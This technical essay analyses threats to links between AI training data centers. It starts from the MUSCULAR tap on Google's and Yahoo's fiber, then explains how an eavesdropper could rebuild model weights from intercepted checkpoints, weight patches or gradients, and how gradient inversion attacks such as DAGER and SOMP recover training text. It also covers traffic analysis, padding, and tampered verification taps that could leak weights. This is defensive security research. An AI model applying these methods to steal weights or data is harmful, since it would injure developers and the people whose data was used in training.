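Suspicion fell on Level 3, an American carrier whose cables both companies used. Level 3 first responded on October 31, saying that it complied with the laws of each country where it operated. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link That Gave The Feds A Way* took this as a hint that the company had given access and could not legally discuss it. When Perlroth and Markoff asked about Google's and Yahoo's data in November, Level 3 did not answer directly. It said that it gave governments access to customer data only when the law of the country where the data was located compelled it to.

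According to the Benton Institute's *Level 3 says Global Crossing deal with U.S. did not allow for*, Level 3 also denied that a security agreement between its subsidiary Global Crossing and the US government required it to help with "unauthorized surveillance". None of these statements rules out a lawful order in Britain. Other carriers said little. DW's *Conspicuous silence* (2013) reported that some analysts suspected secret court orders had forced American carriers to comply and forbidden them to talk about it. A carrier that knew nothing could have said so, which makes the silence weak evidence that at least one carrier knew, but it does not show which one.

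A later disclosure gives a reason for caution about blaming Level 3. The Intercept (2014) reported that the British carrier Cable & Wireless, code-named Gerontic, was a GCHQ partner. It appears to have helped GCHQ get data from a cable that belonged to a rival, India's Reliance Communications, at an access point in Cornwall called Nigella. That tap was separate from MUSCULAR, but if one carrier can help a state intercept another's cable, Google's and Yahoo's use of Level 3 doesn't establish that Level 3 provided the access. The public record supports an access point in Britain and the involvement of a provider's cable or switch, but it doesn't establish which provider was involved, whether its managers knew, or whether a legal order compelled them.

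### How the companies responded

Google had already begun to speed up the encryption of its internal traffic before the Post's story appeared. On October 30 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company had long worried about this kind of snooping and was extending encryption to more of its links, "especially the links in the slide". In early November Google announced that it was encrypting traffic between its data centers. The disclosure may have hurried the work.

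Around the same time, the Post published the screenshots of Google's internal traffic. Mike Hearn, an engineer who worked on security at Google, responded with an angry public post. PogoWasRight.org's *How we know the NSA had access to internal Google and Yahoo* (2013) reprinted part of it. Hearn wrote that Google had designed the system to keep criminals out, and he objected that the agencies had bypassed the courts.

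Yahoo acted later than Google. On October 30 it said that in January 2014 it would begin encrypting users' email on its way to the company, but it declined to say whether it would also protect email moving between its data centers. In mid-November it announced a plan to encrypt all its internal data by early 2014. Microsoft announced similar plans in December.

### How far the comparison with training links goes

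Drummond called the tapped links "our private fiber networks". They were private in the sense that only Google's systems were supposed to use them, but they were not confidential, because people at a carrier or a state agency could still reach the fiber. The same is true of a leased wavelength or a strand of dark fiber between two training sites. A developer would repeat Google's mistake if it encrypted customers' connections but left the link between its own sites in plaintext.

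Large technology companies are much less likely to leave these links unencrypted now. Google and Yahoo committed to encrypting theirs more than a decade ago. MUSCULAR is therefore good evidence that states will tap private links between data centers, but it gives little reason to think they could read the traffic on a well-run training link today.

Proprietary formats would probably give a developer even less protection than they gave Yahoo. The NSA had to sort many kinds of messages from millions of users, and it worked out Narchive without knowing what the transfers were for. A dedicated training link carries far fewer kinds of data, mostly long, regular lists of numbers. If the developer uses publicly available training software, a state can study the format in advance.

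Training traffic is very different from email. An analyst can use a single intercepted email, but a single number from a gradient is useless unless its position among a trillion others is known. The NSA's analysts wanted recent material about particular people and found old messages a nuisance. Someone stealing a model would want one complete and recent copy of the weights, and could then stop collecting. In the reference run, such a copy takes up 2 TB, as much content as MUSCULAR was allowed to send to PINWALE over 33 days.

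That allowance reflected how much the agency wanted to keep for its analysts, and the equipment could take in far more. At a full 20 Gb/s, it would have received 216 TB a day, about 3,600 times as much as the program was sending to PINWALE in early 2013. It still could not have captured the reference run in its ordinary form, which averages 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, or 80 times the capacity of MUSCULAR's machines. Low-communication training with 100 local steps between exchanges reduces that average to 16 Gb/s, so the equipment that the agencies installed in 2010 could have kept up with one direction of the traffic, provided the sites spread their exchanges evenly over time.

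## Could an eavesdropper rebuild a model from its synchronization traffic?

Suppose an eavesdropper can read everything sent between two training sites, as the NSA could with Google's internal traffic. Sometimes that traffic contains the model itself, and the eavesdropper only has to save a copy. At other times it contains only updates, but an eavesdropper who knows the starting weights and records every update can calculate the final weights, as the sites themselves do. If the eavesdropper starts late or misses some of the traffic, how much that matters depends on the training method.

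### Traffic that contains the model

A checkpoint on its way to a backup site is the easiest thing to steal, because a single transfer holds every weight. Some forms of data parallelism also send weights at every step. FSDP and ZeRO, for example, save memory by storing only part of the model on each chip. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chips first combine their gradients and then send one another the updated weights. If a developer spread such a group of chips over two sites, an eavesdropper who read the traffic in both directions would get a new copy of the model at every step. Keeping each group inside one site avoids this.

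Reinforcement learning gives an eavesdropper many more chances, because the trainer keeps sending new weights to the computers that generate samples. Most current systems send every weight in each broadcast, according to *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run across distant sites in which a 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average to reach the computers generating samples.

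Newer systems send only the weights that have changed. Reinforcement learning makes very small updates, and the generators store each weight in a 2-byte format that rounds most of these updates away. In a model with 30 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that about 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one broadcast to the next. For models with 8 to 671 billion weights, a patch listing the changed positions and their new values was 60 to 101 times smaller than the full model. A patch one-hundredth the size of the reference model would be about 20 GB.

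A patch is of little use alone, but an eavesdropper with a full starting copy of the model and every later patch could rebuild the current model exactly. Miahi and Belilovsky sent patches of about 108 MB over the public internet to keep distant copies of a 14 GB model identical to the trainer's. Their runs started from published Qwen models, so an eavesdropper who could read the patches could have downloaded the starting copy. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer for that commercial coding model similarly uploaded compressed differences to shared cloud storage at every step, and clusters in the United States and Europe rebuilt the weights from them. With such a design, a thief who could read the storage would not need to tap the fiber.

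An eavesdropper without a full copy of the model would learn its weights very slowly from the patches. If each patch changes 0.6% of the weights, ten patches cover at most 6%, and the real figure is lower because many of the same weights change repeatedly, as Hu and colleagues found. An old full copy would help the eavesdropper much more. Miahi and Belilovsky's method sends new values rather than differences, so an eavesdropper who missed a patch would hold an outdated value only until that weight changed again.

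### Adding up the updates

In lockstep data parallelism the weights need not cross the link after the run has started, so the eavesdropper has to calculate them. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient at each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient averaged over both sites, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. After T steps the weights are

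θ_T = θ₀ − η(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_T₋₁)

An eavesdropper who reads traffic in both directions sees what each site contributed to every gₜ. They can add up the gradients, multiply by η and subtract the result from θ₀ to get the final model. This takes far less computation than training, because most of the computation in training goes into finding the gradients, which the sites have already done.

Large runs use more complicated optimizers. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v):

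m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

(This omits a small correction to m and v during the first steps.) β₁ and β₂ determine how long old gradients influence the averages, and ε prevents division by zero. The term with λ is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step.

Because AdamW divides by √v, a weight with gradients ten times as large as another's doesn't move ten times as far, so adding up the gradients would give the wrong model. The eavesdropper can compute m and v from the gradients, since both start at zero, but also needs the optimizer's settings, including the schedule for η. An insider could write these few numbers on a slip of paper, and many developers use standard values for some of them. An eavesdropper who has recorded the traffic can also try several guesses and see which one produces the model that best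 predicts ordinary text.

Researchers at MIT have already rebuilt models from gradients copied off a network, in order to back up training. In the system that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, a network switch sends a copy of each finished gradient to a few ordinary servers without GPUs. The servers hold a copy of the model and update it with these gradients, using the same optimizer as the training machines, but never run it on any data. In a test on an image-recognition model with 60 million weights, the servers' weights and optimizer state matched those of the training machines to the eighth decimal place after each step. In another test, the researchers stopped training at every second step and resumed from the servers' copy, and the model learned exactly as it did without interruption.

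Unlike an eavesdropper, the servers started with the right weights and settings and received every packet, and the training machines marked the packets that held finished gradients. But the servers placed each number using the fixed order in which the communication software sends data. An eavesdropper who knew the software and the shape of the model could presumably do the same.

### Unknown starting weights

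The starting weights are random numbers, so nobody can guess them one by one. But both sites must start with the same weights. One site can send them to the other, in which case an eavesdropper who is already listening can record them. Alternatively, both sites can generate them from a shared seed, a short number from which a program produces the whole list.

Even if the eavesdropper has neither, weight decay gradually makes the starting weights less important. At each AdamW step the old weights shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so the share of θ₀ that remains directly in the final weights is the product of these factors over the run. As an illustration, take a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps:

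(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

About 5% of the starting weights remains. The starting weights also influenced every gradient, but the eavesdropper has already recorded the gradients. If the eavesdropper starts with zeros in place of θ₀ and applies every update correctly, the rebuilt model differs from the real one by about 5% of θ₀. An error of this size might do little harm, since many models still work well after their operators round the weights to a few bits. This comparison is only suggestive, because rounding causes a different kind of error.

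The calculation assumes that the learning rate is constant, that every weight decays, and that the eavesdropper knows the settings and misses no updates. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If it fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero over the same 100,000 steps, about 22% of each decayed weight's starting value would remain. Developers also often exempt some weights from decay, and the error in those weights would not shrink.

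The same arithmetic applies to an eavesdropper who starts listening in the middle of a run. Whatever the weights were at that moment takes the place of θ₀, and the eavesdropper's ignorance of them matters less with every captured step:

| Consecutive steps captured | Time in the reference run | Share of the initial error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 74% |
| 50,000 | 5.8 days | 22% |
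| 100,000 | 11.6 days | 5% |
| 200,000 | 23 days | 0.25% |

The table uses the same constant learning rate and decay. The optimizer's running averages recover sooner. With β₂ at its common value of 0.999, less than 1% of the missed history remains in v after 5,000 steps, or 14 hours of the reference run. A late start in a lockstep run therefore delays the thief, but it protects the model only if the thief arrives near the end, when the learning rate is low and few steps remain.

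With low-communication training, in which the sites exchange differences between weights, a late start is a bigger problem for the thief. Miahi and Belilovsky give the standard rule for the outer optimizer, in which Δ is the average difference and m is the momentum:

m ← 0.9m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(0.9m + Δ)

An eavesdropper can apply this rule without knowing the settings of the sites' own optimizers, because the differences already include their effects. But the differences also include the effect of weight decay, so an eavesdropper with a wrong copy of the weights subtracts the same amount from it as the sites subtract from the right one. The error therefore stays the same however long the eavesdropper listens. Only a full copy of the weights, or further training of the flawed model, would correct it.

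Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, reach a similar result for federated learning, in which many organizations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. They show mathematically that even if an eavesdropper intercepts every update from one participant, the eavesdropper's error still depends on the gap between the true starting weights and the eavesdropper's guess of them.

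This obstacle lasts only until complete weights cross the link, for instance in a checkpoint. Decoupled DiLoCo removes it if the syncer is at another site, because the syncer sends out complete weights.

### Missed packets and one-way taps

The system of Bhardwaj and colleagues can't lose a single packet because a backup must be exact, but a thief can accept some errors. Under Adam, one step typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, and language model weights are typically between 0.01 and 1 in size, according to Miahi and Belilovsky. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and the thief misses a packet, each weight whose update was in that packet would be off by about 0.0003, which is hardly noticeable.

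Longer gaps do more damage. An hour-long gap in the reference run misses 360 steps. If the missed updates to a weight pointed in random directions, they would add up to about 0.006, which is a small error for most weights. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to about 0.11, which would spoil many weights. In a low-communication run with 100 local steps between exchanges, missing a single exchange loses 100 steps of training. Gaps don't reliably protect the developer, though, because a tap in a carrier's building can run for weeks without a break, and weight decay slowly repairs the damage in a lockstep run.

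An eavesdropper may have tapped only the fiber strand that carries traffic in one direction. If the two sites simply swap gradients, that strand carries only one site's gradients. The eavesdropper could use them in place of the average across both sites, since the sites train on similar data, but the errors would accumulate, and nothing in the recorded traffic would correct them.

A common form of all-reduce reveals more. Each site sends the other its gradient for half of the weights, adds the gradient it receives to its own, and sends back the total. One strand therefore carries the total gradient for half of the weights and one site's contribution for the other half, so the eavesdropper could rebuild half of the model accurately and the rest only roughly.

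With more sites, a tap on a single link can be enough. When sites pass data in one direction around a ring, they divide the gradient into parts, and each link carries the finished version of all but one part. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' four-machine example, the last machine passes on three of the four finished parts. In a ring of 23 sites, the number in Epoch AI's hypothetical network, each link would carry 22 of the 23 parts. Epoch AI's design sends data in both directions at once, so an eavesdropper would need to tap both strands, but still on only one link.

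Maity and Chakrabarti ran the best published test of partial capture. Eight simulated participants trained a small network to sort images into ten classes, and an eavesdropper intercepted what one of them sent to the central server. If that participant uploaded its full weights, one intercepted message was enough to copy its model. If it uploaded only its updates, the eavesdropper's reconstruction did barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. By the end, the reconstruction classified about 12% of the test images correctly when the eavesdropper caught half of the messages and about 13% when it caught all of them, compared with 55% to 63% for the participant's own model. An eavesdropper who started with a copy of the participant's early model reached 20% to 30%, but this also fell to about 12% when all eight participants took part in every round.

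Maity and Chakrabarti conclude that sending updates gives a model inherent protection. Their result depends on the eavesdropper missing the other seven participants' updates and the server's replies, which contained the complete shared model. A tap on both strands between two training sites would capture both sites' contributions. The experiment is good evidence that one-way capture of a small share of the updates is nearly useless, but weak evidence about a thief who can read the whole exchange. A developer also can't choose which strands an intruder taps, so it can't rely on the intruder capturing only one direction.

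### Compression and volume

Compression doesn't hide the updates. The receiving site decompresses them with a public method that needs no secret key, so an eavesdropper can do the same. Some methods discard part of each update, but the eavesdropper still gets everything the sites apply, since they apply only what they send. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) describes a recovery procedure that works the same way, loading a full checkpoint, then decompressing the stored gradients and applying them one by one until it reaches the latest state.

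Compression helps the eavesdropper by reducing the amount of data to capture and store. In the reference run with 100 local steps between exchanges, each direction carries about 173 TB a day, which fits on nine 20 TB disks. Compressing the differences to one sign per weight would reduce this to about 11 TB a day, which fits on one disk.

The uncompressed lockstep run is much harder to record. Each direction carries about 17 petabytes a day, enough to fill 864 such disks. But an eavesdropper who knows the settings in advance can apply each update as it arrives and then discard it. Their machines would need to hold the weights and the optimizer's averages, about 12 TB at 4 bytes per number, and take in 3.2 Tb/s from the two directions combined.

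The servers that Bhardwaj and colleagues used give a rough idea of the cost. Each had 28 processor cores and two 100 Gb/s network connections, and one of them could update a model with 6.7 billion weights in half a second. If the speed scales in proportion, eight such servers could update a trillion weights every 10 seconds, and 16 could receive the traffic. Bursts would require more connections or large buffers, and nobody has tested the system on a model of this size. Still, a few racks would be a small expense for a state and would fit in a carrier's building, though not in an amplifier hut. The main disadvantage is that, without a recording, the thief cannot try again if one of the settings turns out to be wrong.

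### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism is a much bigger obstacle to an eavesdropper. Each site keeps the gradients for its own layers, so the link carries no weight updates to add up.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat to pipelines, in which participants join a run repeatedly under false names and collect different layers each time. Its defense changes the weights on both sides of each boundary from time to time, using a random matrix and its inverse, so that layers collected at different times no longer fit together. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched layers took at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch. That figure doesn't apply to an ordinary pipeline, which lacks this defense. The defense would do little against a wiretapper, because neighboring participants send each other the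 matrices.

The intermediate results that cross the link still depend on the weights. In a pipeline of three sites, both the inputs and the outputs of the middle site's layers travel over fiber. An eavesdropper who recorded both could train new layers to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and every step would supply tens of millions of examples. The layers at the first and last sites would be harder to copy, because the input text and the final predictions stay inside those buildings. The new layers would only imitate the originals, and training them might take a lot of computation. No published experiment seems to have measured how much for a frontier-sized model.

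A pure pipeline therefore comes closer to being a defense than any other obstacle to theft. A developer loses much of this protection if the run also uses data parallelism between sites, as large runs may, and all of it if an unencrypted checkpoint crosses the link.

### Has anyone done it?

As of 2026, there appears to be no published demonstration of an outsider rebuilding a large language model from intercepted synchronization traffic. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists "direct gradient theft" as a type of attack, with federated learning as an example, but this does not show that anyone has stolen a large model this way. An obscure demonstration may exist, and a state that had succeeded would not publish the result.

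The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the attack would fail. The attack uses the same arithmetic as an ordinary training run, and the MIT backup system has carried it out accurately on a small model. No one has tested how good a model a thief could build with late, incomplete or one-way traffic, or with slightly wrong settings.

A thief who could read the traffic would probably look first for a checkpoint or a full weight broadcast, since either one reveals the whole model in a single transfer. Rebuilding the model from gradients takes days or weeks of nearly complete capture, along with knowledge of the optimizer. Developers therefore have the most to lose if someone reads the traffic on links that carry complete weights.

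## What else does the traffic reveal, in plaintext and when encrypted?

Gradients are computed from training text, so someone who can read the link may recover that text as well as the model. Researchers have recovered text word for word from the gradients of small batches typical of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Nobody seems to have published a similar result for the much larger batches of a frontier run. Encryption hides the text and the weights, but an observer can still measure how much data crosses the link and when, which reveals a good deal about the run.

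### Matching the gradient

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the gradient for any text. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) turned this into an attack. The attacker makes up some dummy data x, computes the gradient ∇L(x) that the model would produce on it, and compares the result with the intercepted gradient g. The attacker then adjusts x to reduce

distance(∇L(x), g)

and repeats this until the two gradients nearly match. By then x should resemble the real data.

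The method suits images better than text, because a pixel can change by a small amount but there is nothing halfway between one word and another. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the 2019 method recovered only part of the training text of BERT, an early language model. A later method, LAMP, scored 73 out of 100 for word overlap when recovering one short sentence from a GPT-2 gradient, but only 9 with eight sentences in the batch.

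These attacks assume the attacker knows the model's design and current weights, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) points out. An eavesdropper who has been rebuilding the model from its updates would have approximate weights. If the developer is fine-tuning a published model, the eavesdropper can download the starting weights.

### Why small batches leak exactly

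*DAGER* (2024) presents the first method that recovers whole batches of text exactly from a language model's gradients. It relies on a property of linear layers, which multiply each token's list of numbers by a matrix of weights. The gradient for that matrix is a sum with one term per token:

G = x₁g₁ᵀ + x₂g₂ᵀ + … + x_b g_bᵀ

Here xₜ is the list that enters the layer for token t, gₜ is the error signal that comes back for that token, and b is the number of tokens in the batch. Each term is an outer product, a matrix in which every column is a multiple of xₜ. Every column of G is a weighted sum of the lists x₁ to x_b, so the rank of G (the number of independent directions among its columns) can't exceed b.

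Suppose a layer is three numbers wide and a batch has two tokens, with x₁ = (1, 0, 2) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and error signals (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The columns of the gradient G are then (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 5) and (0, 1, 1). In each column, as in x₁ and x₂, the third number is twice the first plus the second. An eavesdropper who sees only G can find this rule and test every token in the vocabulary against it. A token represented by (1, 1, 1) fails, so it was not in the batch. But if the batch had contained a third token that broke the rule, the columns would normally span all three dimensions, and every token in the vocabulary would pass because there would be no rule to test against.

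DAGER runs this test on two layers. At the first attention layer, it checks every token in the vocabulary and keeps those that pass. At the second, it builds sentences from those tokens one token at a time. It can test each partial sentence before the rest is built because, in GPT-style models, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In one example, GPT-2 had processed 32 sentences with 391 tokens. The first test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second identified exactly the 32 correct ones.

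DAGER can recover larger batches from wider models, so larger models are easier targets for the same batch. On GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide, it recovered batches of 32 short film reviews almost perfectly but scored 3 out of 100 on batches of 64. On LLaMa-2 7B, which is 4,096 wide, it scored at least 98 on batches of 128 sentences, though each batch took over two hours. Taking several local steps before sharing an update, as in low-communication training, did not protect a small dataset. After GPT-2 had made ten passes over 16 reviews, DAGER recovered them from the combined update with a score of 95.

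### How far the attack reaches

A fine-tuning batch of 32 examples with 100 tokens each has 3,200 tokens, well within DAGER's limit for a model 16,000 numbers wide. The largest DeepSeek v3 batch that Epoch AI reports has 63 million tokens. At the same width, that is about 3,900 tokens per dimension, or nearly 2,000 if the eavesdropper had the separate gradient of one of two sites. In either case, a test based on rank would accept every token in the vocabulary.

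Language is repetitive, so a large batch might still produce a gradient with only a few important directions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the gradient of the model's output scores, rather than of a layer's weights, for batches of up to 500,000 tokens. Fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of that gradient, but a nearly exact copy needed up to 30,000, more than the width of the hypothetical model above. If weight gradients behave similarly, an eavesdropper could learn something about the dominant patterns in a large batch but could not use them to pick out individual sentences.

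Newer attacks depend less on a strict test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches for lists of numbers that lie as close as possible to the directions in the gradient, and only then looks up the nearest real tokens. Developers sometimes add random noise to gradients to protect the data. Under such noise, DAGER's score fell almost to zero, while TIGER scored above 70 at moderate noise levels. But TIGER assumes the attacker also knows how many sequences the batch contains and how long each one is, and its tests on GPT-style models used small batches.

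The method in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) works beyond the rank limit. It assembles many candidate sentences, computes the gradient of each, and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the intercepted one. On batches of 16 long film reviews, with a model of 6 billion weights, it scored 76 out of 100 against DAGER's 32. Such a batch can contain 8,192 tokens, twice the model's width. Li and Li report still recovering meaningful text from batches of 128.

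That makes the rank limit a weaker protection than it seemed in 2024, but it probably doesn't make attacks on frontier batches practical. The attacker has to compute a gradient for every candidate sentence and needs at least as many candidates as there are real sentences, so attacking one step of a frontier run this way would take at least as much computation as the step itself. The candidates would also have to include the real sentences, which is much harder to arrange for a hundred thousand documents than for a hundred.

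Some large models still have one weak point because they route each token to a few specialized parts of a layer, called experts. An expert's gradient is a sum over only the tokens sent to it, so an expert that handles very few tokens in a batch could fall below the rank limit even when the whole batch is far above it.

### Word lists and more direct leaks

The model's embedding table holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row when that token appears in the input. If a token never appears in a batch, the gradient for its row is zero, so an eavesdropper can tell from the nonzero rows which tokens were used, but not their order. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) notes that these rows do not show how many times each word occurred, but that in models that also learn a row for each position, the gradient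 shows the length of the longest sentence.

Many models use the same table to embed input tokens and to choose output tokens, so every row gets a nonzero gradient. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) works around this by selecting the rows with the largest gradients and solving for the tokens that best explain them.

A list of the tokens in a batch is revealing if the batch consists of medical notes, but much less so if it comes from a frontier training run. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a batch of 63 million tokens contains each token almost 500 times on average, so most of the vocabulary will be on the list. An eavesdropper who watched for weeks might still notice when rows for a particular language or programming notation became more active, and learn roughly what mix of data the developer uses.

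Other kinds of synchronization traffic can leak text without this algebra. In reinforcement learning, distant sites may send the samples to the trainer. In pipeline parallelism, the intermediate results cross the link as a separate list of numbers for each token, with no summing to obscure them. An eavesdropper who had the first site's layers could recover each token by trying candidates until one produced the observed list. Those layers are the hardest part of a pipeline to steal, so this is mainly a risk when the developer starts from a published model.

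### Size and timing under encryption

Encryption turns all this into ciphertext, but ordinary encryption of network packets leaves their sizes and timing visible, and a training run produces an unusually regular pattern. In the reference run, a burst of 2 TB crosses in each direction every 10 seconds. An observer can measure the step time from the interval between bursts and count the bursts to learn how many steps are complete. When a run fails and restarts, the bursts stop, a large one-way transfer may follow as a site loads a checkpoint, and the bursts resume. If they stop for good, the run has probably ended.

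The size of a burst also suggests the size of the model. If the sites send V bytes in each direction per exchange, at s bytes per value, the number of weights is roughly

N = V / s

For the reference run, dividing 2 TB by 2 bytes gives the correct count of one trillion weights. But the observer has to guess s and assume that each burst covers the whole model once, and both guesses can be badly wrong. The table shows what an observer who assumes 2 bytes per value would conclude about the same trillion-weight model under different arrangements.

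| What the sites send | Size of each burst | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 2 bytes per value | 2 TB | 1 trillion |
| Gradient at 4 bytes per value | 4 TB | 2 trillion |
| Gradient at 1 byte per value | 1 TB | 500 billion |
| Only the sign of each value | about 125 GB | about 63 billion |
| One of 24 equal fragments, at 2 bytes per value | 83 GB | 42 billion |

Other jobs on the same link would also mislead the observer, as would pipeline parallelism, because its traffic volume depends on the number of tokens. The size of a checkpoint could help the observer work out the gradient precision. With AdamW, the reference run's checkpoint is 10 TB, five times the size of a gradient exchange. That ratio fits 2-byte gradients, whereas 4-byte gradients would give a ratio of 2.5.

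*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of what traffic patterns reveal. It describes a tool built for a cloud operator that wanted to diagnose customers' slow training jobs without looking inside their software. The tool uses only network records, such as the time, size, source and destination of each transfer. It identifies the boundaries between training steps from long gaps between transfers. It classifies a pair of GPUs as pipeline-parallel if all their messages within a step are the same size, and as data-parallel if the sizes vary. It then corrects some mistakes by checking these labels against the groups that data-parallel GPUs form.

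From one minute of records, the tool correctly identified the type of parallelism for every communicating pair in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. In another test of the same size, its timeline of the training differed from the software's own logs by less than 0.3%. This is strong evidence that an observer doesn't need to read the contents of the traffic. But Jiang and colleagues worked inside the data center, where they could see the address of each GPU. Someone tapping an encrypted link between sites might see only a single stream that mixes the traffic of thousands of GPUs. They could probably still work out the step time, but the layout of the parallelism would be harder to recover.

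Smaller studies of federated learning suggest the same. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attacker at a Wi-Fi access point who uses packet sizes, timing and bursts to infer which type of neural network a device is training. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) applies standard classifiers to the same problem.

There is more research on encrypted traffic between chatbots and their users, where the leaks are worse. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites one attack that reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from the lengths of its tokens, and a benchmark in which classifiers identified the model with an average accuracy of 97.7% across models. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that rewording the prompts weakens this kind of identification but doesn't remove it. These figures don't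 apply to training links, because a chatbot sends its answer in small pieces whose sizes depend on the words, while a gradient is the same size whatever the text. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because a weight patch's size depends on how many weights changed, and a sample's size depends on its length.

An observer of encrypted training traffic can therefore learn about the run, including how large it is and how close it may be to finishing, but cannot steal the model or its data. A rival might pay for this information, and a saboteur could use it to choose the most damaging moment to cut a cable.

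### What padding costs

The developer can hide the pattern by padding, which means sending dummy data whenever there is nothing real to send. If both kinds are encrypted, an observer sees a constant stream. Suppose the sites keep the link at a constant rate of R terabits per second. Each exchange in the reference run is 16 terabits, so it takes 16/R seconds, and the dummy share of the traffic is 1 − 1.6/R:

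| Constant rate in each direction | Time for one exchange | Dummy share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 32 Tb/s | 0.5 seconds | 95% |
| 3.2 Tb/s | 5 seconds | 50% |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 10 seconds | 0% |

The slower rates waste less capacity but slow the training, unless the sites can overlap the exchange with computation. There seems to be no published measurement of these effects on a real multi-site run. The burden of padding is probably small on dark fiber, because the developer has already paid for the capacity and the transponders emit light whether or not there is data to send. Some optical encryptors hide traffic patterns automatically, since they scramble the whole signal, including the idle periods. The burden is much greater on shared networks, where dummy data takes capacity from other users or adds to the bill.

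The dummy traffic has to continue through failures and between runs to hide restarts and the end of a run. Even then, an observer may be able to learn some of the same things from a site's electricity use.

### Taps that verify what a data center computes

Some researchers want to use network traffic to enforce agreements between governments on AI development. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but they can't see what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident taps on the connections of every AI chip or server. The taps would record random samples of the data, and inspectors would check them against the operator's account of the programs it had run. Joint monitoring of traffic in and out of a data center could also make it harder to smuggle out weights, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI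 Development* (2025).

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, gives a more detailed design. Its taps record the time of each message and a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original, and send inspectors no readable data. The operator keeps the data. Inspectors later pick some hashes, and the operator loads the matching data into a secure group of computers that recomputes the hashes and checks the declared work. Stock exchanges already use similar hardware to record trading traffic.

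The note estimates that taps at a data center's outer edge would cost less than 0.01% as much as the facility, and that sampling traffic between its chips would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much. The first figure assumes that most edge traffic consists of answers to users, about 600 Gb/s for a site with 200,000 GPUs. That assumption doesn't hold for multi-site training, because the reference run alone averages 3.2 Tb/s in both directions combined. But the note also estimates that the materials for tapping 60 Tb/s, close to the run's highest bursts, would cost $885,000, so hardware cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

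Storage is a bigger problem. To answer any challenge about the reference run, the operator would have to keep 17 petabytes a day for each direction or recompute old gradients bit for bit, which is difficult on large clusters. One alternative in the note is for the taps to store samples of the data, but the taps would then hold secrets. If a tap kept a random 1% of every full weight broadcast in a reinforcement learning run, it would have a value for about 63% of the weights after 100 broadcasts and over 99% after 500, which would take three and a half days at one broadcast every ten minutes.

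A tap that is supposed to output only hashes could leak data if someone had tampered with it. If it produced a 32-byte hash for every megabyte of the reference run's traffic, it would output about 550 GB of hashes a day in each direction. A tap that sent stolen weights in place of those hashes could export the whole 2 TB model in four days. To prevent this, nacicankaya proposes that the operator put its own splitter on the tap's output and recompute the hashes, which would expose any substitution. Subtler leaks, for example through the exact timing of messages, are harder to rule out.

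Encryption makes the taps hard to place. A tap on the fiber between sites records only ciphertext, while a tap inside the encryption boundary can read everything and becomes a target for spies. The note suggests that operators hand over encryption keys once they are no longer in use. This is risky for a training link because an old key still decrypts old recordings. A spy who recorded an encrypted checkpoint and later obtained its key would have a model that might be only a few months out of date.

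## How is a link carrying terabits per second encrypted?

Encrypting a terabit link takes many encryption circuits working in parallel. The traffic crosses the fiber on separate wavelengths, each fed by its own port, and each port can have a circuit that encrypts at the port's full speed, which is called line-rate encryption. The reference run needs four 400 Gb/s ports in each direction for its average rate and 80 for its bursts.

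Ordinary processors could encrypt the traffic too. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) reports that software took 0.21 to 0.23 seconds to encrypt a gigabyte with AES-GCM, the most common method on fast links. If each stream of data occupies one core, the reference run would need about 44 cores at each site for encryption and about as many for decryption.

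A large cluster can spare that many cores, but its training traffic normally bypasses them. GPUs in different machines exchange data by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card copies data directly into another machine's memory. RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication (*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, 2026), so gradients leave a server as plaintext unless the network hardware encrypts them. The paper's prototype encrypts the traffic in a programmable switch, which stops passive eavesdropping but not active attacks.

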